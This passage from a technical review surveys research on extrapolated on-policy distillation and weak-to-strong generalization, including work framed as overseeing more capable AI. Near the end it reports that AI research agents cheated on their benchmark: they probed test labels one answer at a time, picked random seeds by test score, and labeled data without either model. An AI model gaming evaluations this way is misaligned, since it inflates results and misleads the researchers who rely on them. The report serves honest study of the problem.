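| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 18.3 |

ExOPD left Qwen3-4B 14 points below its score before training. But ordinary distillation also made three of the four students worse, and it harmed Llama much more than ExOPD did. Something in the training was harming students even at $\lambda = 1$, where the target is a teacher better than the students.

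The two setups differ in several ways:

| | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per training step | 1,024 | 16 |
| Training steps | 50 | 500 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B on the 2024 AIME competition | 21.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-4B teacher's average lead over the untrained student | 30.6 points | 2.8 points |

The most likely cause seems to be the batch size. Li and colleagues averaged each update over 1/64 as many responses, which makes its random error about eight times larger, and they took ten times as many steps at the same peak learning rate. Yang and colleagues mention that using more prompts per step made their training smoother.

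The size of the teacher's lead also matters. When reinforcement learning has raised a model from 15% to 46%, its log-ratios probably contain a lot of information about what makes an answer correct. A teacher that is only 2.8 points better provides much less to amplify, and even slight damage from training will outweigh it. A small lead can't explain the R1-Distill result, though, because that teacher led by 16 points. Running ExOPD on these four pairs with 1,024 responses per step would be a simple test of how much batch size matters.

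### The variance argument

Li and colleagues blame the noise that extrapolation adds to the reward. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.4, while the comparison policy gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With $\lambda = 1.25$, a student that matches the teacher gets a reward of 0.17 for the first token and −0.14 for the second, so its reward depends on which token it samples.

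Let $\ell$ be the log of the student's probability for a token minus the log of the teacher's, and let $g$ be the teacher's log-ratio against the comparison policy. At a given point in the text, the variance of the reward over the student's next token is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\ell) + (\lambda-1)^2 \operatorname{Var}(g) - 2(\lambda-1)\operatorname{Cov}(\ell, g).$$

Li and colleagues measured these terms on the R1-Distill pair and got

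$$0.0096 + 0.153(\lambda-1)^2 - 0.0421(\lambda-1).$$

At $\lambda = 2$ this is 12.6 times its value at $\lambda = 1$, which fits the poor result at $\lambda = 2$. At $\lambda = 1.25$, however, it is 0.0086, slightly less than at $\lambda = 1$. The covariance is positive, which means the student had already moved beyond the teacher on some of the tokens the teacher favours, and the penalty for doing so cancels part of the extra reward. So their measurements don't explain why ExOPD scored three points below ordinary distillation on this pair at $\lambda = 1.25$.

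Extra noise can't be the problem at the very start of training either, because the student is then identical to the comparison policy. Every token's reward is exactly $\lambda$ times the ordinary one, so the signal grows as much as the noise. Extra noise could still be a problem in the middle of training, when the student is close to the teacher but hasn't yet moved past it.

### Extrapolating hidden states

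RIDE avoids this noise by extrapolating something the model computes rather than samples. At every layer and every position in the text, a language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and its output layer turns the last of these into next-token probabilities. RIDE runs the teacher and its earlier checkpoint on the student's text and sets a target for each of the student's hidden states:

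$$h^* = h_T + (\lambda - 1)(h_T - h_C),$$

where $h_T$ is the teacher's hidden state and $h_C$ the comparison policy's. If one of the numbers is 2 in the comparison policy and 4 in the teacher, the target at $\lambda = 1.25$ is 4.5. The student trains to reduce its squared distance from the target. This works only if all three models have the same architecture and a common origin, so that each number plays the same role in all of them.

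Another reason to work with hidden states, according to Li and colleagues, is that the output layer obscures much of what reinforcement learning changed. On the R1-Distill pair, the 512 directions to which the output layer responds least accounted for 80% of the change in the final hidden states, but only 30% of the resulting change in token scores. A method that uses only token probabilities therefore gets a weak signal about most of the change.

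RIDE's average was higher than the teacher's on all four pairs, by 1.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 points. On every pair but R1-Distill, the lead was smaller than one standard deviation between training runs (about one point), so it is fairer to say the students matched their teachers. The better evidence for extrapolation is that RIDE beat the same method at $\lambda = 1$ on every pair, by 1.0 to 4.1 points.

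It is less certain whether the direction matters. On R1-Distill, RIDE scored 56.4, compared with 55.0 for pushing the target the same distance in a random direction and 54.5 for matching the teacher's hidden states. But in a separate set of single runs, RIDE with the same $\lambda$ scored 55.4, only 0.4 points above the random push.

### Longer answers

ExOPD tends to make answers longer. In Li and colleagues' tests on R1-Distill, the average response grew from about 7,000 tokens at $\lambda = 1$ to 8,700 at $\lambda = 2$, and the share of responses in the required format fell from 81% to 64%. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from answers that were unfinished or incorrectly formatted.

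The length limit can affect whether extrapolation seems to help. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *ErrOPD*) trained a 1.7B student for 30 steps using Yang and colleagues' setup. A larger $\lambda$ lowered accuracy when they stopped responses at 16,000 tokens, but raised it when they allowed 32,000, because more of the long answers could finish.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the log-ratio reward favors longer responses. Fang, Wang and Pei suggest that the log-ratio may be too high for some rare tokens that prolong or repeat the reasoning, and that extrapolation would then make these tokens common. Li, Jiang and colleagues note that nothing in the objective rewards finishing. A response that hits the length limit still gets the usual reward for each token, and it has no end-of-response token to receive credit for stopping.

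The training reward doesn't reveal the problem, since Yang and colleagues found that the reward rose as the answers got longer. This is over-optimization, as in the example of the rigged programs. Aiming past the teacher doesn't always make answers longer, though. RIDE's responses were slightly shorter at $\lambda = 1.25$ than at $\lambda = 1$.

### Extrapolating only where the student agrees

*REOPD* replaces the single $\lambda$ with a separate value for each token. It keeps the ordinary distillation reward and multiplies the extra reward by a weight

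$$q = \exp\!\left(-\frac{e^{x} - x - 1}{\tau}\right),$$

where $x$ is the log of the teacher's probability for the token minus the log of the student's. In the experiments $\tau$ was 0.007, which makes the weight very strict. It is 1 if the two probabilities are equal, 0.51 if the teacher's is 10% higher, and practically zero if the teacher's is twice the student's. The student therefore has to match the teacher on a token before any extrapolation applies there. A second control adjusts the overall strength from batch to batch, up to a maximum equivalent to $\lambda = 2$.

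In mathematics the method scored 47.66 and ExOPD scored 47.47, a difference of seven responses out of 3,840. The two runs of ordinary distillation in the same paper differed by about as much. In programming the method scored 63.45, just below the teacher's 63.49. So the method hasn't taken students further than a well-chosen fixed $\lambda$, but it does make strong extrapolation safer. The average $\lambda$ was about 1.85 by the end of training, and removing the token weight lowered the mathematics score to 43.4, below the teacher's.

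The weight measures agreement between the student and teacher, so it can't detect a mistake they share. Where they agree on a wrong step, *REOPD* extrapolates at full strength.

### Limiting the distance from the teacher

In D²-OPD, Fang, Wang and Pei separate the direction of extrapolation from its distance. The direction combines two log-ratios, one comparing the teacher with its own earlier checkpoint and the other comparing it with the original student, and gives more weight to whichever of these two models is closer to the teacher. To limit the distance, they cap the target's KL divergence from the teacher at $\epsilon$ at every point in the text, however large the log-ratios are.

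The limit controls how common a rare token can become. If the teacher gives a set of tokens a total probability of $\rho$, the target can give them at most

$$\frac{\epsilon + \log 2}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\rho$ at one in 10,000, the bound is 18%, compared with 50% for such tokens without a limit. But 18% is still high for a bad token, and it applies to just one position in a response that may have thousands. Making the token a hundred times rarer only lowers the bound to 12%.

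The method had the highest average of any tested in three settings, with one training run for each result:

| Teacher and student | Student at start | Ordinary distillation | ExOPD | D²-OPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to a 4B base model | 19.6 | 27.6 | 32.1 | 47.2 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-4B to a 1.7B base model | 4.8 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 22.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-30B to an 8B base model | 27.4 | 38.9 | 33.8 | 46.3 | 78.4 |

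In the first setting, removing extrapolation lowered the score by 13 points, while removing only the hard limit lowered it by 3.9. In the third, relaxing the limit raised the score from 43.2 at $\epsilon = 1$ to 48.5 at $\epsilon = 16$. These results are much better evidence for extrapolation than for a tight limit. None of the students came near its teacher, so extrapolation helped them catch up here.

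### Amplified mistakes

*ErrOPD* tests whether students pick up a teacher's mistakes. Li, Jiang and colleagues asked models to score eight items in a structured list, and trained a teacher to end the list one item early in about a fifth of its answers. Before distillation, the students almost never did this. After 42 steps with forward KL, they made the mistake 13 to 23 percentage points more often, depending on the model. With reverse KL, the increase was less than 0.05 points, because a reverse-KL update is tiny for a token that the student hardly ever writes. This is also what kept students from learning new facts.

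This protection doesn't always last. In three of eight runs, a Qwen3 student trained for 210 steps instead of 42 picked up the mistake. The protection also depends on whether the student already makes the mistake before training. On the same model, reverse KL passed it on within 42 steps if the student started out making it in as few as 0.11% of its answers.

Extrapolation usually had no effect on the mistake in students that hadn't picked it up, but made it far more common in those that had. The table gives the share of the students' answers that ended early, compared with 19.4% for the teacher. The last student made a different mistake, running past the end of the list.

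| Qwen3 student | Before distillation | After, $\lambda = 1$ | After, $\lambda = 1.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | under 0.05% | 0% |
| Made the mistake sometimes | 1.3% | 21% | 49% |
| Made it more often | 3.8% | 20% | 39% |
| Often ran past the end | 0% | 9% | 95% |

The formula for the extrapolated target predicts about 43% and 33% for the second and third students, fairly close to the observed rates. It also explains why the student that started with fewer mistakes ended up with more. The comparison policy was the student's own starting checkpoint, so a mistake that was rarer at the start had a larger log-ratio. In the last case, the student learned from the teacher to stop at the end of the list, which also led it to stop too soon, and extrapolation turned this into a near-total failure.

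An ordinary test might miss this. When the Qwen3 students always chose their most likely token, their lists stayed almost perfectly valid, even though in sampled answers they copied the mistake as often as the teacher made it. Li, Jiang and colleagues recommend checking sampled answers as well.

Li and colleagues, who developed RIDE, cite an earlier version of the paper, titled *The extrapolation cliff in on-policy distillation of near-deterministic structured outputs*, for the claim that extrapolation can make such outputs collapse. The current version supports a narrower claim. With one exception among the many runs, $\lambda = 1.4$ was harmful only where the student already made the mistake or a related decision carried the mistake over.

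### An 8B student ahead of a 30B teacher

The largest lead over a bigger teacher comes from SD-OPD, which Fang, Zhong and colleagues published in November 2026. Their 8B student averaged 76.1% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 73.8% for its 30B teacher, and was ahead on four of the six. In the other four pairings of student and teacher, the student's average was below the teacher's, though SD-OPD beat ordinary distillation and ExOPD every time.

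SD-OPD strengthens the student's own changes since pretraining where the teacher's signal points the same way, rather than scaling up the teacher's log-ratio. Once the student gives a token clearly more probability than the teacher does, the teacher's signal opposes the change and the update stops, so the method mostly doesn't push the student's probabilities past the teacher's. The student can still outperform the teacher because it keeps behaviors that ordinary distillation would have removed, much as protecting successful actions helped agents.

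Fang, Zhong and colleagues chose this signal because the gap between teacher and student is largest on the tokens that matter least. On average, it was 3.5 times as large for wording and formatting tokens as for mathematical ones. But the teacher's approval is essential. When they removed it, the student reinforced its own changes unchecked and ended up writing answers of 5 to 13 tokens, all of them wrong.

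### Where the improvement comes from

None of these methods checks answers during distillation. ExOPD, RIDE and *REOPD* get their information about what is correct from the teacher's own reinforcement learning, through the log-ratio or the difference in hidden states. *RISE*, a 2026 method by Li, Yavuz and Joty, uses no separate teacher for its direction. Li and colleagues describe it as extrapolating along a model's own path through reinforcement learning, so it depends more directly on the reward used in that training.

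The students may also have had much of the ability already. Yang and colleagues' ExOPD student rose from 21.5% to 62.7% on the 2024 AIME, but Qwen3-4B scored 61.3% on the same test before any training in Li and colleagues' experiments, presumably because they let it reason at length. SD-OPD raised Qwen3-8B from 26.5% to 80.4%, but the same model scored 75.0% as a teacher in the D²-OPD experiments. These comparisons are rough because the sampling settings differ. On the 2025 AIME, the ExOPD student's 56.1% was also well above the 48.8% that Li and colleagues measured. Still, students that beat their teachers in these experiments often scored only a few points higher than the same model could in another mode.

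## Why do strong models outperform the weak models that label their data?

The cap argument assumes that the student can represent its target exactly. A student larger than its teacher may fail to copy the teacher's mistakes, and can then outperform a perfect copy.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could train AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a small language model in place of the people. Each experiment had three steps:

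1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on half of a dataset, using correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Let the supervisor label the other half, and fine-tune a larger pretrained model on those labels. This model is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune the larger model on correct labels instead, to measure the ceiling.

The student in step 2 never sees a correct label, so if it matched its supervisor perfectly, it would be exactly as accurate. (The supervisor passes on only its labels, and not how its own training changed its probabilities.)

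Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that copies the supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

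| Task | PGR from training on weak labels | Effect of the best extra step |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Above 0.2 even across the widest gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Nearly 0.8 across the widest gap, with a confidence loss |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more when the gap was small | Higher, with intermediate models |
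| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 higher, after training on the responses' text |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors left some chess models worse than they were before. Larger chess students also recovered less of the gap between their supervisor's performance and what they could achieve with correct labels. Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before. This helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

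The preference task is the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots, and its results were the weakest. Burns and colleagues measured only how often the student predicted people's choices correctly. They didn't train a chatbot on its predictions or test it under changed preferences.

### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

The students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. They typically agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some wrong answers. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, well before it had seen all the data once. This resembles the overshoot in distilled agents. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points over training to the end, but identifying the peak requires correct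 labels.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes. Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain this, since GPT-4 can presumably represent a much smaller model's behaviour. It seems more likely that a large pretrained model can quickly pick up a pattern in the correct answers but not in a small model's mistakes.

The confidence loss makes disagreement easier. Let $w$ be the supervisor's probabilities, $s$ the student's, and $\hat s$ the student's own favourite answer with a probability of 1. With CE for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the new loss is

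$$\beta\, \mathrm{CE}(w, s) + (1-\beta)\, \mathrm{CE}(\hat s, s).$$

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 0.3, which would reverse its answer. The loss with $\beta = 0.5$ pulls it toward $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.65$, so it still answers "yes".

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, the student's answers matched the correct labels more often than they matched its training labels. The second term works like sharpening, so it should help only if the student's first guess is usually good. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than without it.

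### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a condition under which the student must win. Let $d$ be the average squared difference between two models' outputs. Then

$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \;\le\; d(\text{supervisor}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{supervisor}).$$

The last term, the misfit, is how much the student still disagrees with its supervisor after training. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

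For example, suppose a question has two wordings, and the right output is 0.8 for both. The supervisor gives 0.9 for one wording and 0.3 for the other, so its average squared error is $(0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13$. The student's internal features treat the two wordings as the same, so it has to give one number for both. The best fit to the supervisor's outputs is their average, 0.6. The student's misfit is then 0.09 and its error is 0.04, which equals $0.13 - 0.09$. Most of the supervisor's error came from treating the two wordings differently, which the student cannot do.

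The proof requires the student's possible functions to form a convex set, which means that the average of any two of them is also possible. This is true if training changes only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. The set must also contain the true function, and the student must be the supervisor's projection onto the set, which is the member closest to the supervisor.

If the student moved a small fraction $t$ of the way toward the truth, it would stay inside the set, because the set is convex. Its squared distance from the supervisor would become

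$$d(\text{student}, \text{supervisor}) + 2tK + t^2\, d(\text{student}, \text{truth}),$$

where $K$ is the average of (truth − student) × (student − supervisor). The student is already as close as it can get, so this can't be smaller than the first term for any $t$, and $K$ can't be negative. Setting $t = 1$ turns the expression into the supervisor's own squared distance from the truth, which must therefore be at least the misfit plus the student's error.

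The student's guaranteed gain thus comes from its failure to match the supervisor exactly. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) point out in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* that a student that can represent its supervisor exactly will learn to copy it, leaving no misfit and no gain. But a developer can't guarantee a gain by stopping training early to leave some misfit, because the inequality holds only for the student that matches the supervisor as closely as it can.

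Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for students that can only approximate the truth. If the best possible student has an error of $\varepsilon$, the bound has an extra term that grows like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that term is on the order of 0.1, enough to cancel a misfit of 0.05.

### Which direction of KL?

Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the inequality to classification, where KL divergence replaces squared distance. For the guarantee to hold, the student must minimize reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{supervisor})$, whereas standard training on labels minimizes forward KL. The inequality bounds the forward KL from the truth to the student, which differs from the usual cross-entropy loss only by a constant.

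The two wordings show why the direction matters. If the outputs are probabilities of "yes", the supervisor's KL divergence from the truth averages 0.289.

| Student minimizes | Its answer | Misfit | Bound on its error | Its actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.66 | 0.243 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Forward KL | 0.60 | 0.205 | 0.084 | 0.092 |

With forward KL, the student still beats the supervisor, but by less than the misfit, so the inequality fails.

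Ordinary classifiers don't form a convex set, since the average of two logistic classifiers usually isn't a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this problem by training an average of $k$ classifiers on top of the student's features, which adds an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$. They used 100 classifiers to train three larger GPT-2 models on labels from the smallest. On all four text datasets, larger students had more misfit and lower loss. The gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, mainly because the students couldn't represent the correct answers exactly. When they measured error against the best student trained on correct labels, the gain was much closer to the misfit.

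### Averaging over possible supervisors

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes the convexity assumption and the assumption that the student can represent the truth. It averages over the randomness in training, such as which examples the supervisor saw. The inequality then has an extra term, which is zero if the student's output equals the average output of all the supervisors that could have produced that student.

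Suppose the truth is 0.8 and two equally likely supervisors output 0.9 and 0.5. A student that outputs 0.7 after training on either one has a squared error of 0.01, while the supervisors' average squared error is 0.05. The difference, 0.04, is the misfit. If the truth were 0.2 instead, the supervisors' average error would be 0.29 and the student's would be 0.25. The gain is the same, but most of the error remains because both supervisors are wrong in the same direction. Voting has the same limitation when people share a misconception.

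In a simplified regression model, Xu and colleagues prove that a student approaches this average as it gets larger, while its misfit with any individual supervisor stays above zero. Their theory also predicts that combining several supervisors helps. To test this, they fine-tuned several copies of a supervisor, each on different data. Students trained on the copies' combined predictions had lower loss than students with a single supervisor.

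For classification, the theory predicts that confident students do better, which fits the success of the confidence loss. It also suggests using reverse cross-entropy, which is less sensitive to how unsure the supervisor is, but the evidence for this is mixed. Reverse cross-entropy raised a 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 66.0% to 67.5% on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness, but lowered it from 96.0% to 94.9% on one about harmlessness. Using the reverse loss only where the supervisor was unsure beat ordinary cross-entropy on both datasets, reaching 69.2% and 96.1%.

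### Which errors the student inherits

If the gain depends on which errors the student can't express, the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for students that fit a linear layer to fixed features. With squared loss, the student's error is the error it would have even with correct labels, plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student's features can express.

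They construct two cases in which the supervisors' average error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would follow if the student had an error floor of 2 and the supervisors' error consisted of separate parts of 4 and 1. The student's error would then be 3 if it inherited only the smaller part and 6 if it inherited only the larger.

We can't tell from the misfit which case applies. In another of their examples, two possible worlds have the same supervisor labels, student outputs and misfit of 1, but different correct answers. In one, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the error rises by 1. In the other, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so it falls by 3. We can't tell these worlds apart using unlabelled data, however much we have. The original inequality avoids this problem only by assuming that the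 floor is zero.

A few correct labels can be enough to choose how to weight $m$ supervisors. The choice involves at most $m - 1$ unknowns, so the number of labels needed doesn't depend on how many features the student has. The theory predicts that ranking supervisors by accuracy will sometimes pick the wrong one, and that two students may need different supervisors for the same task. It doesn't cover students whose features change during training, which includes most fine-tuned language models.

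### Complementary knowledge

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose that the student gains because the two models know different things. They measure how similar two models' mistakes are, corrected for chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}},$$

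where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. The full measure also takes the models' probabilities into account and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that students improved more on tasks where they had been less similar to the supervisor before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of that correlation may arise because the researchers measured improvement from the student's own starting point. A student that starts out bad at a task both differs from a good supervisor and has more to gain. After the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation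 weakened to −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

The average accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Combined knowledge of the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels | 89.2% |

The supervisor is better than the untrained student here because it has already trained on the task. "Weak" describes the supervisor's size and potential.

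To separate the two sources of improvement, Goel and colleagues looked at questions on which the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels disagreed. When the supervisor was wrong, the weakly trained student still answered correctly 71.9% of the time, and it can't have learned those correct answers from the supervisor's. It was also right on 42.2% of the questions the supervisor got right, which they attribute to knowledge transferred from the supervisor. The 42.2% probably overstates the transfer. Burns and colleagues had turned these tasks into two-way choices, so a student that made different random mistakes from the one trained on correct labels would also get some of these questions right.

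If this account is right, gains should shrink as models improve. Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, which would leave them less to learn from each other.

### Bringing out what pretraining taught

Burns and colleagues instead favoured the explanation that the strong model can already do the task, and the weak labels only show it which task to do. Several of their results fit this. Prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning them on correct labels, so the ability was easy to elicit.

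They also tested how clearly the student's internal features encode the right answer by training a linear classifier on them with correct labels. The classifier scored 72% on the original model's features and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, so training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the features. Fine-tuning on correct labels scored 82%.

If the student's knowledge comes from pretraining, a student with too little pretraining should fail to outperform its supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, using 1-billion-parameter models as supervisors. Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to surpass the supervisor. Later students surpassed it, and the improvement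 eventually levelled off. On one dataset, a linear classifier's accuracy on the students' features explained about 90% of the variation in the students' results.

This is weaker evidence for elicitation than it seems. Yao and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of each frozen checkpoint, so the earliest checkpoints, which were barely pretrained and not yet strong students, would probably have done badly even with correct labels.

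Their theory describes the student's knowledge as a direction in a high-dimensional space. A randomly initialized student points almost at right angles to the truth, and training can't find the right direction even with correct labels. Pretraining puts the student in a region around the truth. In that region, a student at distance $D$ from the truth is pulled toward it by the loss with a strength of at least $\mu D$, while the supervisor's errors push back with a strength of at most $\phi$. The student therefore improves as long as $D$ is greater than $\phi/\mu$, which is 0.2 when $\mu = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0.1$.

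The theorem doesn't fully explain why the student outperforms its supervisor. If the supervisor lies in the same region, it must also be within $\phi/\mu$ of the truth, because training would not move a student that matched it exactly. The bound can therefore show that the student is closer to the truth than its supervisor only if the supervisor lies outside the region.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies how a small neural network's features change during training. The student's pretraining has identified a small subspace that contains the relevant feature, but not the feature's direction within it. If the inputs have 10,000 dimensions and the subspace has 100, the student needs about $100^{3/2} = 1{,}000$ labels to find the feature, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That number would be the same if the inputs had a million dimensions.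 The student also keeps the features it has learned for other tasks.

Here too, the guarantee only brings the student's error down to roughly the supervisor's, so it explains how weak labels can efficiently bring out knowledge the student already has, but not why the student becomes more accurate than the supervisor on that task. Awano and Suzuki show that standard fine-tuning on the supervisor's task can destroy features for related tasks. But in that comparison, standard fine-tuning uses generic inputs, while the weakly supervised student trains on inputs it generates itself, mostly from the relevant subspace, so much of its advantage may come from the inputs.

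The elicitation and complementary-knowledge explanations differ on whether the student can learn facts that only the supervisor knows. If weak labels only bring out knowledge the student already has, it should never learn them. The 42.2% figure suggests that some transfer happens, but the 71.9% figure and the prompting results suggest that elicitation accounts for more of the student's lead.

### Automated research on the problem

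Much of the later progress came from methods that rely more on what the student already knows. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model look for such methods. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was to predict which chat response people prefer.

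Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours and costing about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows how the student's knowledge comes in. It asks the untrained student which response is better, using several prompts and both orders of the responses. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and combines the two opinions with Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives response A a 70% chance of being better, and the supervisor, which is right 60% of the time on such examples, picks B. The combined probability of A is

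$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = 0.61,$$

so the student trains on a label that leans toward A, against the supervisor. The method then repeats the process twice with the newly trained student's opinions.

The agents' best method also worked for checking mathematics and code when Wen and colleagues allowed changes only to its settings. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the untrained student's own guesses were much worse. They also tried the Bayesian method at production scale, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, but the score improved by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they elicited the larger model's judgments poorly, because they used only a single-token choice between A and B.

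The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could label solutions without either model.
- On code, they ran the programs to see whether they worked, and grouped solutions by which model had probably written them.
- They trained with many random seeds and kept whichever scored best on the test.
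- They changed one test answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label.

Wen and colleagues chose the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to cheat on. But the agents could submit answers as often as they liked, so the test set in effect became part of their training. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high. The transfer to mathematics and code is better evidence that the best method works, although both tests used the same small models.

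### Knowing when to trust the supervisor

A developer can also leave out the labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal state whether its answer is correct. They train the network on a dataset with known answers, then use it to score the supervisor's answers on a new dataset. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

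The table gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests, in percent:

| Student | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.6 | 77.3 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

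Students trained on trusted labels did significantly better than students trained on correct labels in one of the eight pairings and about as well in five.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the student's score before training. PGR measures it from the supervisor's score, so it can be high simply because the student was already good at the task. For OLMo2-13B in the table, random weak labels recovered only 12% of the improvement that correct labels would have given, while trusted labels recovered 96%. The random weak labels would get a PGR of 0.83, but the student's PGR was already 0.81 before any training.

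With the Qwen supervisor, 98% of the trusted labels were correct, even though the supervisor got barely half of the test questions right. The student is therefore matching the supervisor's behaviour only on questions the supervisor gets right, which is a stronger target than the supervisor's overall policy. The labelled dataset provides the information about which questions those are, so the premise that the learner's only information is the target's behaviour no longer holds.

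Filtering the labels mattered less in mathematics. A supervisor that solved 4.3% of a set of competition problems raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score from 18.9% to 26.0% with unfiltered labels and to 26.6% with filtered ones. Correct labels raised it to 27.4%. Most of the gain didn't depend on picking out the correct labels. Similarly, students in the distillation experiments learned as much from problems their teachers had failed as from those the teachers had solved.

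Trust functions transferred well to new datasets in the same format, such as from one multiple-choice test to another. They became less reliable when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles, so a developer still needs correct labels for a task similar to the new one.

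## Can a weak model's improvement train a stronger model?

A strong model that learns from a weak model's labels has to overcome the weak model's mistakes. If developers kept a copy of the weak model from before its own training, the strong model can instead learn from how that training changed the weak model. A weak model that went from solving 20% of problems to solving 50% is a poor example for a strong model that already solves 80%, but the changes that raised its score might help the strong model too.

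### Copying the change

In Direct-OPD, the method that Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, developers run reinforcement learning on a small model and keep the checkpoints from before and after. The log-ratio between the two becomes the reward for a larger student. A KL penalty with weight $\alpha$ discourages the student from drifting away from its own starting checkpoint:

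$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y)}\right] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{student}}$ is its starting checkpoint. Dividing by $\alpha$ and collecting the logarithms gives

$$\frac{J}{\alpha} = \log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{student}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

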